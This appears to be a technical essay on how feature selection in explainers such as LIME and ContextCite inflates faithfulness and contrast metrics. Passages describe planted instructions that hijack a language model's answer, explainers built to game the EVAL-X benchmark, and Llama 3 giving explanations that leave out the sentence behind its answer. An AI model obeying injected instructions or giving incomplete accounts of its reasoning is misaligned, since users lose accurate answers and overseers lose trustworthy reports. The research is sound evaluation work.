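Every row uses the same black box. Keeping two words lowers the score, because both classes keep the same two and rescaling makes the words' shares more similar across the classes. Keeping three makes the score infinite, because the third word kept for the first class is missing from the second. The score stays finite only if every word kept for the first class is also present for the second.

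Someone who tried all four settings and reported the highest finite score would choose one word per class. A reader comparing the two explanations could then conclude that the classes depend on entirely different words, when both depend on all four words.

A bounded measure would limit the damage but not prevent it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed about 0.69. It would still rise from 0.02 with all four words to its maximum with only one.

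With LIME, this kind of inflation requires at least three classes, because LIME keeps the same words for both classes when there are only two. Mersha and colleagues tested LIME on tweets with three labels (positive, negative and neutral) and on film reviews with two. Its contrastivity ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 on the tweets and from 0.58 to 0.72 on the reviews. The review scores are puzzling, since the obvious ways to convert LIME's two-class weights give either zero or infinity. Mersha and colleagues don't say how they handled zero or negative weights or how many words LIME kept, so their results can't show whether selection affected these scores.

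An uncapped divergence could also distort an overall ranking. Mersha and colleagues combine contrastivity with three other metrics, giving each of the four a weight of one quarter. The other three can add at most 0.75 to the total, while a divergence of 13.8 would add about 3.5.

### Changing how many features count as selected

An evaluator can raise some contrasts by moving the cut-off between selected and unselected features, without changing the explanation. The additive model from earlier has contributions of 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the explanation reports them exactly. The signed contrast is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, while the last column uses the absolute values of both.

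| Features selected | Output with only these | Output without these | Signed contrast | Contrast of absolute gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 9 | −2 | 11 | 7 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | −3 | 13 | 7 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 | 9 | −2 | 11 | 7 |
| All six | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Moving the cut-off from two features to four raises the signed contrast from 7 to 13, but the contrast with absolute gaps stays at 7. The four positive features alone push the output to 10, which is 3 above the original prediction. The signed version counts that overshoot in the explanation's favor, while the absolute version counts it as a failure to reproduce the prediction.

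The absolute version has its own weakness, because selecting all six features scores as well as selecting the best two. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) points out a similar loophole in Anchors, a method that looks for a set of features sufficient to keep the black box's decision the same with high probability. An anchor that includes every feature always meets this requirement.

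*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts faithfulness metrics by whether they check that the features marked important matter, that the features marked unimportant don't, or both. A metric with only one of these checks is especially easy to satisfy by changing how many features are selected. An explainer could pass the first check by marking a single feature that obviously matters, and the second by marking nearly every feature as important, which leaves few unimportant ones to test.

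The way people display explanations can also change the number of selected features. For image classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues asked LIME for ten super-pixels and suggested highlighting only those with positive weights. In an additive model, the set of all positive features maximises the signed contrast. An evaluator who scored the highlighted patches would therefore let the number of features vary from image to image, and would tend to use the number that gives each image its highest contrast.

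Measurements confirm that the cut-off can matter a great deal. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) scored LIME and SHAP by removing different numbers of their top-ranked features. Some of the average scores were:

| Black box and explainer | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |
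| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |

On the neural network, LIME leads SHAP by 0.145 when the evaluator removes three features, and the two are nearly equal when it removes 82. A benchmark that scored LIME at three features and SHAP at 82 would report a lead of 0.249. The paper takes the decline in LIME's score as a sign that its top three features are important to the network. That may be correct, but comparing the methods at different numbers of features would still be unfair. For XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, the number removed made almost no difference, so the effect also depends on the model being explained.

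The best cut-off can also differ between inputs. *CID* (2025), which compares its own measure of feature importance with LIME and SHAP, notes that the predicted probability may change direction as features are removed, and suggests interactions, correlations and non-linearities as causes. If an evaluator tries several cut-offs on each input and keeps the best, the average score will rise even when the explanations contain no new information about any input.

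### Measuring the fit on the perturbations that chose the features

Some evaluators score the surrogate's fit instead of removing features. A common measure is R-squared, the share of the variance in the black box's output that the surrogate accounts for. It is a contrast in a loose sense, because it compares the surrogate's squared error with the error of a constant prediction:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i')\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(f(z_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

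Here $\bar f$ is the average output over the perturbations. The measure is too optimistic when it is computed on the same perturbations $z_i$ that the explainer used to choose its features. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating faithfulness on those perturbations and suggested using the estimate to choose between families of surrogate, which would add another selection on the same data. *LIMEtree* (2020) likewise describes fidelity as the surrogate's loss over all sampled points. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) uses the R-squared on LIME's neighbourhood samples as its fidelity score for each prediction.

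Suppose a black box has fifty on/off features and returns 1 when an even number of them are on. If the perturbations switch each feature on independently half of the time, no single feature is correlated with the output, so a linear surrogate that uses any small set of features has a true R-squared of zero. In a sample of 100 perturbations, each feature will still have a squared correlation with the output of about 0.01 on average, by chance. Five features chosen in advance would together give an R-squared of about 0.05. Choosing the five with the largest squared correlations would give about 0.2, because those correlations are about four times the average.

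Statisticians call a closely related problem Freedman's paradox, after David Freedman, who demonstrated it in 1983. His data had 100 rows and 51 columns of random numbers, according to *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox* (2010). One column served as the outcome and the rest as predictors. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated the experiment 1,000 times. A regression on all fifty predictors had an average R-squared of 0.50, even though none had any relation to the outcome. Alexej then kept the predictors with p-values below 0.25 and refitted the regression on the same data, which gave an average R-squared of 0.31. About 12 or 13 predictors would pass that test by chance, and a set of that size chosen in advance would average only about 0.13.

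*Example* (2015), a teaching page on stepwise regression, reports a single simulation of the same size. R-squared was 0.462 with all fifty variables, 0.229 with six that the procedure selected, and 0.095 with two. Six variables chosen in advance would give an R-squared of about 0.06 on average, and two would give about 0.02.

In both simulations, R-squared fell when the procedure dropped variables. Reusing the perturbations therefore doesn't let a sparse explanation beat a dense one on raw R-squared, at least when both use ordinary least squares. Reuse does give the sparse explanation an unfair advantage over feature sets of the same size that the explainer did not select using those data. It can also favour sparsity when the metric adjusts for the number of features, because the adjustment accounts for the features that remain but not for the search that selected them. From Alexej's averages,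 adjusted R-squared would be about zero for the full regression and about 0.2 for the selected one.

Koriche and colleagues observed the same advantage for dense models on the perturbations used for fitting. They compared LIME with several linear explainers on 16 tabular datasets, explaining ten predictions from each. One explainer limited the total size of the weights instead of their number and returned dense explanations. On 15 datasets, its fitting error was lower than that of LIME with five features, and on the other dataset the two errors were equal to three decimal places.

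The optimism is inversely proportional to the number of perturbations. With 5,000 equally weighted perturbations, choosing the best five of fifty noise features would give an R-squared of about 0.004. LIME's text explainer uses proximity weights that make 5,000 perturbations equivalent to roughly 3,300 equally weighted ones, which would raise the figure to about 0.006. Optimism is a bigger problem for a long text with a small sample. Choosing the best ten of 300 noise words on 1,000 equally weighted perturbations would give an R-squared of about 0.06, compared with 0.01 for ten words chosen in advance.

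Koriche and colleagues compared the error on the perturbations used for fitting with the error on fresh ones. With five features per explanation and 5,000 perturbations, the average errors never differed by more than 0.005, on a scale where 1 means predicting the wrong one of two classes. For LIME, the published averages differ by at most 0.001. The gap did not grow noticeably with the number of features in the data, which ranged from 12 to 1,652. Reusing perturbations is therefore a weak explanation for a large difference in fit at that sample size, but it could matter with only a few hundred.

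Evaluating the surrogate on fresh perturbations removes the problem. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measures LIME's fit on a neighbourhood defined after the surrogate is built and used only for evaluation. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) does the same when comparing LIME with its own surrogates, using between 500 and 10,000 perturbations to build them.

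An explanation may also gain an advantage if the explainer and the metric alter inputs in similar ways. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) suggests that a shared perturbation logic can significantly increase a faithfulness correlation. This is an interpretation of the paper's results, and new random draws from the same procedure would not test it.

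An explanation can also fit fresh perturbations well but do poorly on another measure. Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with an exact solver that also used five features but had to reproduce the original prediction. LIME had the lower error on fresh perturbations on 14 of the 16 datasets. They then measured relevance error, which is how much the black box's outputs differ from the original prediction on inputs that the explanation cannot distinguish from the original. LIME did worse on 15 datasets, with an error 1.3 times as large at the median. Their own method aims for relevance, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Still, both explainers kept five features and the evaluation used fresh data, so neither sparsity nor data reuse explains the reversal.

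### What selection cannot change when the number of features is fixed

Deleting small feature scores does not change the value of many removal metrics. At a fixed $k$, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, PGI and PGU depend only on which features are in the top $k$. Two explanations with the same top $k$ therefore get the same metric value if the evaluator uses the same removal operator and random draws for both.

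In the example with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and four of 0.05, setting the last four to zero raised the ratio from 4 to infinity but did not change comprehensiveness at $k=2$, because the evaluator removes the same two features either way. A different removal operator would change comprehensiveness by the same amount for both versions of the explanation.

Selection can change a fixed-$k$ score by changing which features reach the top $k$. In LIME this can happen because the perturbations make the columns correlated. Suppose a black box gives a review a starting probability of 0.24, adds 0.40 for "superb", 0.20 for "moving" and 0.15 for "crisp", and subtracts 0.22 for "slow". The prediction with all four words is 0.77. A dense least-squares surrogate recovers the four effects exactly, and its top two features by magnitude are "superb" and "slow".

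If every pair of columns has a correlation of one third, close to what LIME's word deletion produces in long texts, "slow" tends to be present when the three positive words are, and their effects mask its own. Once "superb" is in the model, "moving" explains more of the remaining variation than "slow" does, so the LASSO path and forward selection keep "superb" and "moving". The `highest_weights` setting fits all four words jointly and keeps "superb" and "slow", like the dense explanation.

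| Words kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Signed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" and "moving" | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| "superb" and "slow" | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.17 |

LASSO raises the contrast from −0.17 to 0.67 but leaves out "slow", the word with the second-largest effect. This choice is reasonable by the surrogate's standard, because "superb" and "moving" fit LIME's perturbations better than "superb" and "slow" do. If LIME deleted each word independently, "superb" and "slow" would fit better. The black box would be the same in both cases, so the change in score comes from the way LIME samples deletions.

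The gain also depends on how the evaluator ranks the features in the dense explanation. If it ranked them by signed value instead of magnitude, the top two would also be "superb" and "moving", and the two explanations would get the same score.

### Ties among the features that selection drops

Selection also affects a removal metric when $k$ is larger than the number of features in the explanation. Suppose LIME keeps only the first two features of the six-feature model and the evaluator needs a top four. The features with contributions of 2, 1, −1 and −2 all have a score of zero, so the evaluator has to choose two of them with no guidance from the explanation. The signed contrast is 13 for the best of the six possible choices, 1 for the worst and 7 on average.

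Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order. If a synthetic dataset lists its informative features first, such a routine will keep them ahead of any uninformative features they tie with, purely by accident. An explanation that gives every feature a score of zero would then appear to rank them very well.

Common settings can produce many ties. If LIME keeps ten words from a 100-word text, the other 90 are tied, and two of the five cut-offs that DeYoung and colleagues average over (20% and 50%) include some of those tied words. In a 300-word text, four of the five cut-offs include tied words.

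The area between two deletion curves also depends on how the evaluator breaks ties. For the six-feature model, the complete ranking gives an area of about 7.2. With only two features ranked, the area averages about 4.8 over all possible orders of the other four. If the evaluator creates one removal order by reversing the other, the area can range from 2.5 to 7.2, depending on the order of the tied features. If the evaluator breaks ties in the same order for both curves, their effects cancel and the area is always about 4.8, though this exact cancellation depends on the model being additive.

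Dropping features lowers the expected area in this example because the dense explanation had ranked them correctly. If a sparse explanation scores more than 4.8, the excess comes from an ordering of the dropped features that the explanation does not contain. If the dense ranking of those features had been mostly noise, replacing it with ties could have raised the expected score, and the increase might have reflected a better explanation.

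The table shows how selection can affect each type of metric and when it can inflate the score.

| Type of metric | How selection affects it | When the score can be inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio or difference of score totals | It sets small scores to zero | The dropped features have real effects |
| Model contrast score | It removes a region's score for one model | The region loses more of its average for the model that relies on it less, although it does influence that model |
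| KL contrastivity | It keeps different features for different classes | A feature kept for the first class is missing for the second, although both rely on it |
| Signed removal contrast with a variable cut-off | It changes how many features count as selected | The explainer or evaluator can choose the most favourable number |
| R-squared on the fitting perturbations | It finds features that match the output by chance | There are few perturbations and many candidate features, and the comparison ignores the search |
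| Removal metric at a fixed $k$ | It has no effect if the top $k$ set stays the same | The set changes for reasons unrelated to the black box, or $k$ exceeds the number of features kept |
| Deletion curves and averages over many cut-offs | It replaces part of the ranking with ties | The tie-breaking rule happens to produce a good order |

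## When does a sparse explanation deserve its higher score?

A sparse explanation deserves a higher score when it describes the black box more accurately than the dense one. This can happen because a surrogate's weights are only estimates. An explainer that fits 100 weights to a small number of perturbations will get many of the weights wrong, and a selection step that mostly discards features with wrong weights can leave a better list.

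### Less noise when few features matter

The errors come largely from interactions between features, not from randomness in the model, since most black boxes are deterministic. A linear surrogate can't represent interactions, so their effects look like random scatter around its predictions, and with few perturbations some of that scatter ends up in the weights.

Suppose a black box has 100 on/off features. Five of them raise the output by 0.10 each, the other 95 have no effect on average, and interactions add scatter with a standard deviation of 0.10. The explainer draws 120 perturbations, switching each feature on independently with probability 0.5. A dense least-squares fit estimates 100 effects from 120 data points, so each weight has a typical error of about 0.05. By a normal approximation, two or three of its top five features will be irrelevant features given large weights by chance.

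LASSO starts by comparing each feature with the output separately. The typical error at that stage is about 0.03, and on average fewer than one of the five highest-ranked features is irrelevant. Removing these five lowers the output by about 0.42, compared with about 0.24 for the dense explanation's top five. The higher comprehensiveness score is deserved because both sets contain five features and LASSO's initial five include more that matter.

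When there are fewer perturbations than features, infinitely many sets of weights can fit the data exactly, and least squares cannot determine which set is right. LASSO can still work if few features matter. According to a standard result, the number of perturbations it needs grows roughly in proportion to $k\log d$, where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number that matter. Going from 98 features to 872 raises $\log d$ by less than half, while the minimum number of perturbations for least squares rises about ninefold.

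The formula leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give the required number directly. It also assumes that the perturbations switch features on and off independently, which LIME's text perturbations don't quite do. And it gives no reduction when many features matter. With 60 relevant features out of 100, $k\log d$ is about 276, more than the number of features.

### Tracing a language model's answer to its sources

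*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning. Its method scores each sentence in a set of supplied documents for its influence on a language model's answer to a question about them. It repeatedly removes a random set of sentences, dropping each sentence with probability one half, and records how likely the model is to produce the same answer from the rest. It then fits a LASSO regression to the log-odds of that probability and uses the coefficients as scores. Unlike LIME, it gives all perturbations equal weight, and unlike K-LASSO, it doesn't fix the number of features or refit the coefficients.

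Each perturbation requires another run of the language model, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 to 256 of them. In one example, 32 were enough to fit a surrogate for a context of 98 sentences. They first checked whether answers depend on only a few sentences by removing sentences one at a time. They called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement in the answer by at least a factor of two. Often only a few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts.

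They then compared LASSO with ordinary least squares on 1,000 news summaries and 1,000 answers to search questions, measuring how well each surrogate predicted the effects of removals not used to fit it. LASSO produced an accurate surrogate from only a few perturbations. This is strong evidence that selection can reduce noise, because the test used held-out perturbations and changed only the regression method. But the test measured prediction error, not a contrast between selected and unselected features.

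For the main comparison with other explainers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two metrics. One was the fall in the log-probability of the original statement after removing the top one, three or five sentences, which is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. The other was the linear datamodeling score:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\{f(v_i)\},\;\bigl\{\textstyle\sum_j \tau_j v_{ij}\bigr\}\Bigr)$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if perturbation $i$ keeps sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\tau_j$ is the sentence's score, $f(v_i)$ is the probability of the original statement, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The metric is high if the explanation correctly predicts which removals lower that probability most. Deleting small scores can't inflate the first metric, which uses fixed cut-offs, and it will usually lower the second if the sentences whose scores were deleted had real effects.

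In tests on three datasets with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 perturbations matched or beat explainers based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. None of these explainers was the same surrogate without LASSO, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from sparsity. ContextCite also identified more influential sentences than KernelSHAP did, especially with few perturbations. Both used LASSO in that test, so the difference must have come from something else, such as how they weight the perturbations.

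When the features were single words, the method still matched or beat its rivals on a reading-comprehension dataset, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than they had been for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words, or that words depend on each other too strongly for a linear surrogate to capture. They also expect problems when several sentences contain the same information, because the answer changes only if all of them are missing.

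Another experiment tested ContextCite on documents with planted instructions that hijacked the model's answer, so the sentence responsible was known. ContextCite ranked that sentence first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones, but there were only about 20 of each. These results don't depend on a contrast metric, although a dense surrogate might also have found such a conspicuous cause.

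Assuming sparsity is only one way to make up for having few perturbations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a later method, AT2, which has no LASSO step and learns from other examples instead. It uses a language model's attention weights, internal numbers that control how much the model draws on each earlier word. AT2 is trained on 2,000 examples, with 32 perturbations each, to learn how much to rely on each group of attention weights. It then needs no perturbations to explain a new answer. It performed about as well as ContextCite did with many perturbations. When the researchers used each method to cut irrelevant passages from the context, AT2 improved the answers more than ContextCite did with 32 perturbations.

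*AttriBoT* (2024) also reports a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than ContextCite and other baselines. It aims to approximate the effect of removing one source at a time from the full context. Measuring accuracy against that effect puts ContextCite at some disadvantage, because ContextCite estimates each source's effect when about half of the others are missing.

### LIME's recall of known features

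Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important features they knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten words per review. They measured recall, the share of those words that appeared in LIME's explanation. Recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets.

The test suited a sparse explainer. LIME was allowed ten words per explanation, the maximum that the models could use. Recall also does not penalize wrong words, so if a decision tree used four words for a review, LIME could list all four along with six irrelevant ones and still get 100%. One of the methods compared with it stopped adding words as soon as the prediction changed, so it could return fewer than ten and lose recall for that reason alone.

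Still, the result is evidence of agreement with the models, because nobody can raise recall by deleting small scores or moving a cut-off afterwards. It is weaker evidence that selection helps. LIME used 15,000 perturbations, far more than the number of distinct words in an ordinary review, so a dense surrogate would probably have had little noise for selection to remove. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't test whether the top ten words from a dense surrogate would have had the same recall.

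### Different features from run to run

Selection can also turn small errors into visible changes in the explanation. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on a 500-tree random forest's prediction for one case from a breast cancer dataset. Only three features appeared consistently, while the others varied considerably between runs. They attribute the variation to the random perturbations and add that LASSO's penalty makes the explainer more likely to select spurious features.

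*OptiLIME* (2020) and *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) also trace the instability to random sampling. Dense explanations have sampling error too, but an error of 0.02 changes a weight by only 0.02, whereas after feature selection it can add the feature to the explanation or remove it.

Suppose two features have effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and the explainer can include only one of them. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the explainer will pick the weaker feature in about 36% of runs. The explanation looks unstable, but comprehensiveness changes by only 0.01 if the effects are additive. Instability is more worrying when the features that replace each other between runs have very different effects, or when someone runs the explainer several times and reports the best score.

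Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *OptiLIME* describes a method that avoids random sampling by using nearby training examples. The method's explanations are stable, but they may approximate the black box badly in regions with few training examples.

### Predicting nearby outputs or supporting the prediction

With the same number of features, LIME usually beat the exact solver of Koriche and colleagues on fidelity error but lost to it on relevance error. The researchers code each feature as $+1$ or $-1$ and define the two errors as

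$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\tfrac14\bigl(w\cdot z-f(z)\bigr)^2\right]$$

$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z)-f(x)\bigr)^2\;\middle|\;w\cdot z=w\cdot x\right]$$

where $x$ is the input being explained, $z$ is a random input near it, and $w$ contains the explanation's weights. Fidelity error $F$ covers the whole neighbourhood, while relevance error $R$ covers only the inputs that the surrogate can't tell apart from $x$. For a classifier, $R$ is the share of those inputs that get a different decision. If an explanation says that a bank approved a loan because of the applicant's income and debt ratio, and the bank would refuse 2% of applicants who match on both, the relevance error is 0.02. This is similar to sufficiency, with random values in place of the other features.

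Koriche and colleagues call the solver's obligation to reproduce the original prediction an anchoring constraint, $w\cdot x=f(x)$. LIME has no such rule.

A small example shows how the constraint can change which features an explainer picks. A lender scores five facts about each applicant. Income and debt each add 2 points if favourable and subtract 2 if not, while three minor facts each add or subtract 1. The lender approves anyone with a total above zero. One applicant has an unfavourable debt level and four favourable facts, so the total is 3 and the lender approves the loan. If all 32 combinations of facts are equally likely and the explanation has no constant term, the errors are:

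| Facts kept | Fidelity error without anchoring | Fidelity error with anchoring | Relevance error with both facts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Income and one minor fact | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.125 |

Income and debt are the best two facts for predicting decisions in general. But this applicant's debt counts against approval and cancels out the income. Among applicants with the same income and debt ratings, the three minor facts decide the outcome, and the lender refuses half of these applicants. Anchoring favours income and a minor fact because the weights have to add up to an approval, and the debt counts against one.

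Anchoring an explanation can reduce its relevance error only if doing so changes the features or their relative weights. Adding a constant of 1 to the income-and-debt surrogate after the explainer has chosen its features would make it reproduce the approval, but the surrogate would still fail to distinguish the same applicants, so its relevance error would stay at 0.5.

In the experiments, LIME missed the original prediction in all 160 cases, by an average that ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on another, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart. LIME's advantage in fidelity tended to grow with this gap, with a correlation of 0.92. Koriche and colleagues therefore call the advantage an artifact. That seems too harsh, since LIME did predict nearby outputs better on most datasets. But its lower fidelity error doesn't show that the features it chose support the prediction.

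LIME's relevance error was sometimes much larger than the exact solver's. It averaged 0.043 compared with 0.007 on a credit-approval dataset, and 0.405 compared with 0.225 on another dataset. Each average covers only ten predictions, and the results varied widely between them, so the fact that LIME's error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets is more convincing than any single gap.

Sampling noise doesn't explain LIME's higher relevance error. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, the exact solver did better with 100 perturbations than LIME did with 100,000. LIME also did worse at every explanation length from one to eight features. On one of these datasets, its error did not fall steadily as the explanation grew, and with eight features it was about four times the solver's. Koriche and colleagues say that LIME selects features with LASSO, but also that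 they kept its default settings. If they used the public package's default selection mode, LIME did not use LASSO and switched selection methods between six and seven features. The comparison would then provide little evidence about LASSO, and the switch could have contributed to the uneven results.

### Telling a real gain from an inflated one

If a sparse explanation scores higher because it contains less noise, its lead should shrink as the explainer draws more perturbations. In the 100-feature example, the lead in comprehensiveness is about 0.18 with 120 perturbations. With 5,000, the typical error of a dense weight falls to about 0.003, both explanations find the five relevant features, and the lead disappears. A lead that comes from deleting small scores doesn't shrink with more perturbations. In the example where selection raised the ratio of score totals from 4 to infinity, the dense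 explanation already matched the black box exactly, so there was no noise to remove.

A lasting lead can still be deserved if the selected features better suit what the metric measures. The exact solver kept its advantage in relevance no matter how many perturbations LIME used, because it chose features that did more to preserve the prediction. An evaluator can check for such a gain by testing the explanation on new inputs with a measure that matches how people will read the explanation.

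In the film review, LASSO raised the contrast by keeping "moving" instead of the more influential "slow". The higher score is deserved if people read the explanation as a list of words that support the positive verdict, but misleading if they read it as a list of the two most influential words.

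## Can the choice of features give away the predicted label?

An explanation that lists only the words supporting a prediction can make the prediction look more certain than it was. Suppose the black box starts with a 45% probability that a review is positive, adds 50 percentage points for "good", subtracts 40 for "bad" and ignores all other words. It gives the review "good acting, bad plot" a 55% probability of being positive. An explanation of the positive class that keeps only "good" omits the main reason for doubt, and the black box gives that word alone a 95% probability of being positive.

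Contrast metrics give a higher score to the explanation that omits an influential word. Keeping only "good" gives an output of 0.95 and removing it gives 0.05, so the contrast is 0.90. Keeping both influential words gives 0.55 and removing both gives 0.45, so the contrast is 0.10.

A further problem arises when the choice of word depends on the label. If an explainer shows "good" when such a review is positive and "bad" when it is negative, anyone who knows the rule can recover the label from the choice. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, call this label leakage. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call it encoding and define it in nearly the same way. An explainer leaks if, for some selection $S$,

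$$p(y\mid x_S)\neq p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{the explainer chose } S)$$

The left side is the probability of label $y$ given the values of the selected features. The right side also conditions on the fact that this explainer selected those features. If the two differ, the selection itself carries information about the label.

### A one-pixel explanation with 96% accuracy

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case among explainers that train two neural networks together. A selector picks a few features of each input, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. Training rewards both networks when the predictor is right, so the selector can learn to identify the label and encode it in its choice of features.

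On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, an explainer called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while giving its predictor only one pixel per image. The selector, which chooses the pixel, encoded the digit it had recognised in the pixel's position. Each image has 784 pixels and there are only ten digits, so there are more than enough positions to give each digit its own.

Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X to detect such codes. It trains a separate model on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden, by maximising

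$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q(y\mid m(x,r))\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the random mask, $m$ replaces the hidden features with a marker that no real feature can equal, and $q$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Because the masks are random, the positions of the hidden features carry no information about the label, so the model has to learn from the visible values. With enough data and capacity, it approximates $p(y\mid x_S)$ for every selection. The evaluator then gives the model the explainer's selections and measures how often it predicts the correct label.

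| Explainer on MNIST | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the EVAL-X model |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance. An earlier test, ROAR, would be less useful here because it retrains a model on the explainer's selections, and that model can learn the code just as the original predictor did. REAL-X, which the same paper introduces, trains its selector with a predictor that learns only from randomly masked inputs, so the two networks can't learn a shared code. Two radiologists also compared four explainers' explanations of 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

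EVAL-X tests whether the selected features predict the label, not whether the black box relied on them. Puli and colleagues note that researchers explaining a model should use labels drawn from the model's predictions instead of the true labels. Even then, a word could score well because it tends to appear alongside words that the black box uses.

### Two ways past EVAL-X

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built two explainers that signal the predicted label and still score well on EVAL-X. They tested both with a BERT classifier on the film reviews in the ERASER collection. They counted an explainer as caught if the EVAL-X model's accuracy was more than 10% below that of the original predictions.

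Their first scheme counts how often each word appears in positive and negative training reviews. For a new review, it takes the classifier's prediction and shows the words in the review that are most strongly associated with that label. It makes no other use of the classifier, so it cannot determine which words influenced the prediction.

The second scheme queries the EVAL-X model itself. An attacker with access to that model can show any single word that makes it output the predicted label. An attacker without access can train substitutes on the same data, since the training recipe is public. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes and chose words by their majority vote.

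| Words shown | EVAL-X accuracy, word-frequency scheme | EVAL-X accuracy, majority-vote scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The original predictions were 92.5% accurate, except in the one-word majority vote, where they were 89.0% accurate. The word-frequency scheme therefore escapes detection with ten or more words, although its result at ten words varied by about five points between training runs of the EVAL-X model. With 20 words it reached 89.4%, a safer margin. The majority-vote scheme passes with one word, fails with ten and passes again with 50 or more. With a single substitute model instead of four, its accuracy typically varied by 10 points or more between runs.

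These attacks are strong evidence that a high EVAL-X score doesn't establish faithfulness, though they cover one dataset with two classes. They are less strange than the one-pixel code, because a word that appears mostly in positive reviews is evidence that a review is positive, and the EVAL-X model should use it. The mistake is to interpret the score as describing the classifier.

Puli and colleagues identified a more basic weakness, using an example in which a label depends on three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ 90% of the time if $c=1$, and copies $b$ 90% of the time if $c=0$. An explainer allowed to show only one flip checks $c$ and shows whichever of $a$ and $b$ the label usually copies, but not $c$ itself.

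A guess based on the value of $a$ alone is correct 70% of the time. But the EVAL-X model guesses correctly 90% of the time from this explainer's selections, because the explainer has already used $c$ to find the right flip. That matches the best possible accuracy with all three flips visible. Puli and colleagues prove that a leaking explanation can't achieve the best possible EVAL-X score if the score is the average log-probability of the label, which takes the model's confidence into account. But when a limit on the number of features makes that score unachievable, a leaking explanation can score higher than one that doesn't leak. In the coin example, the leaking explainer averages −0.44, while one that always shows $a$ averages −0.61.

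The limit matters in practice because features are selected mainly to keep explanations short. Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X on composite images in which a colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X could show only one of the four patches, it always selected the photograph that set the label and left out the colour. Training the selector with an EVAL-X-style predictor therefore did not prevent leakage.

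The STRIPE-X metric subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for any information about the label that the choice of features gives beyond what their values give. If the penalty is large enough, every explanation that leaks this information scores below every one that doesn't. But the penalty has to be estimated with trained models, so estimation errors can still put explanations in the wrong order.

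They also used STRIPE-X on explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt told Llama 3 to list every word it had based its selection on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its explanations scored −2.78, far below −0.69, the lowest possible score in this test for an explanation without leakage.

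### Explaining one class at a time

LIME explains one class at a time, though it has no selector network that could learn a code. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls an explainer class-dependent if its scores change with the class it explains. LIME, SHAP and most gradient-based explainers are class-dependent.

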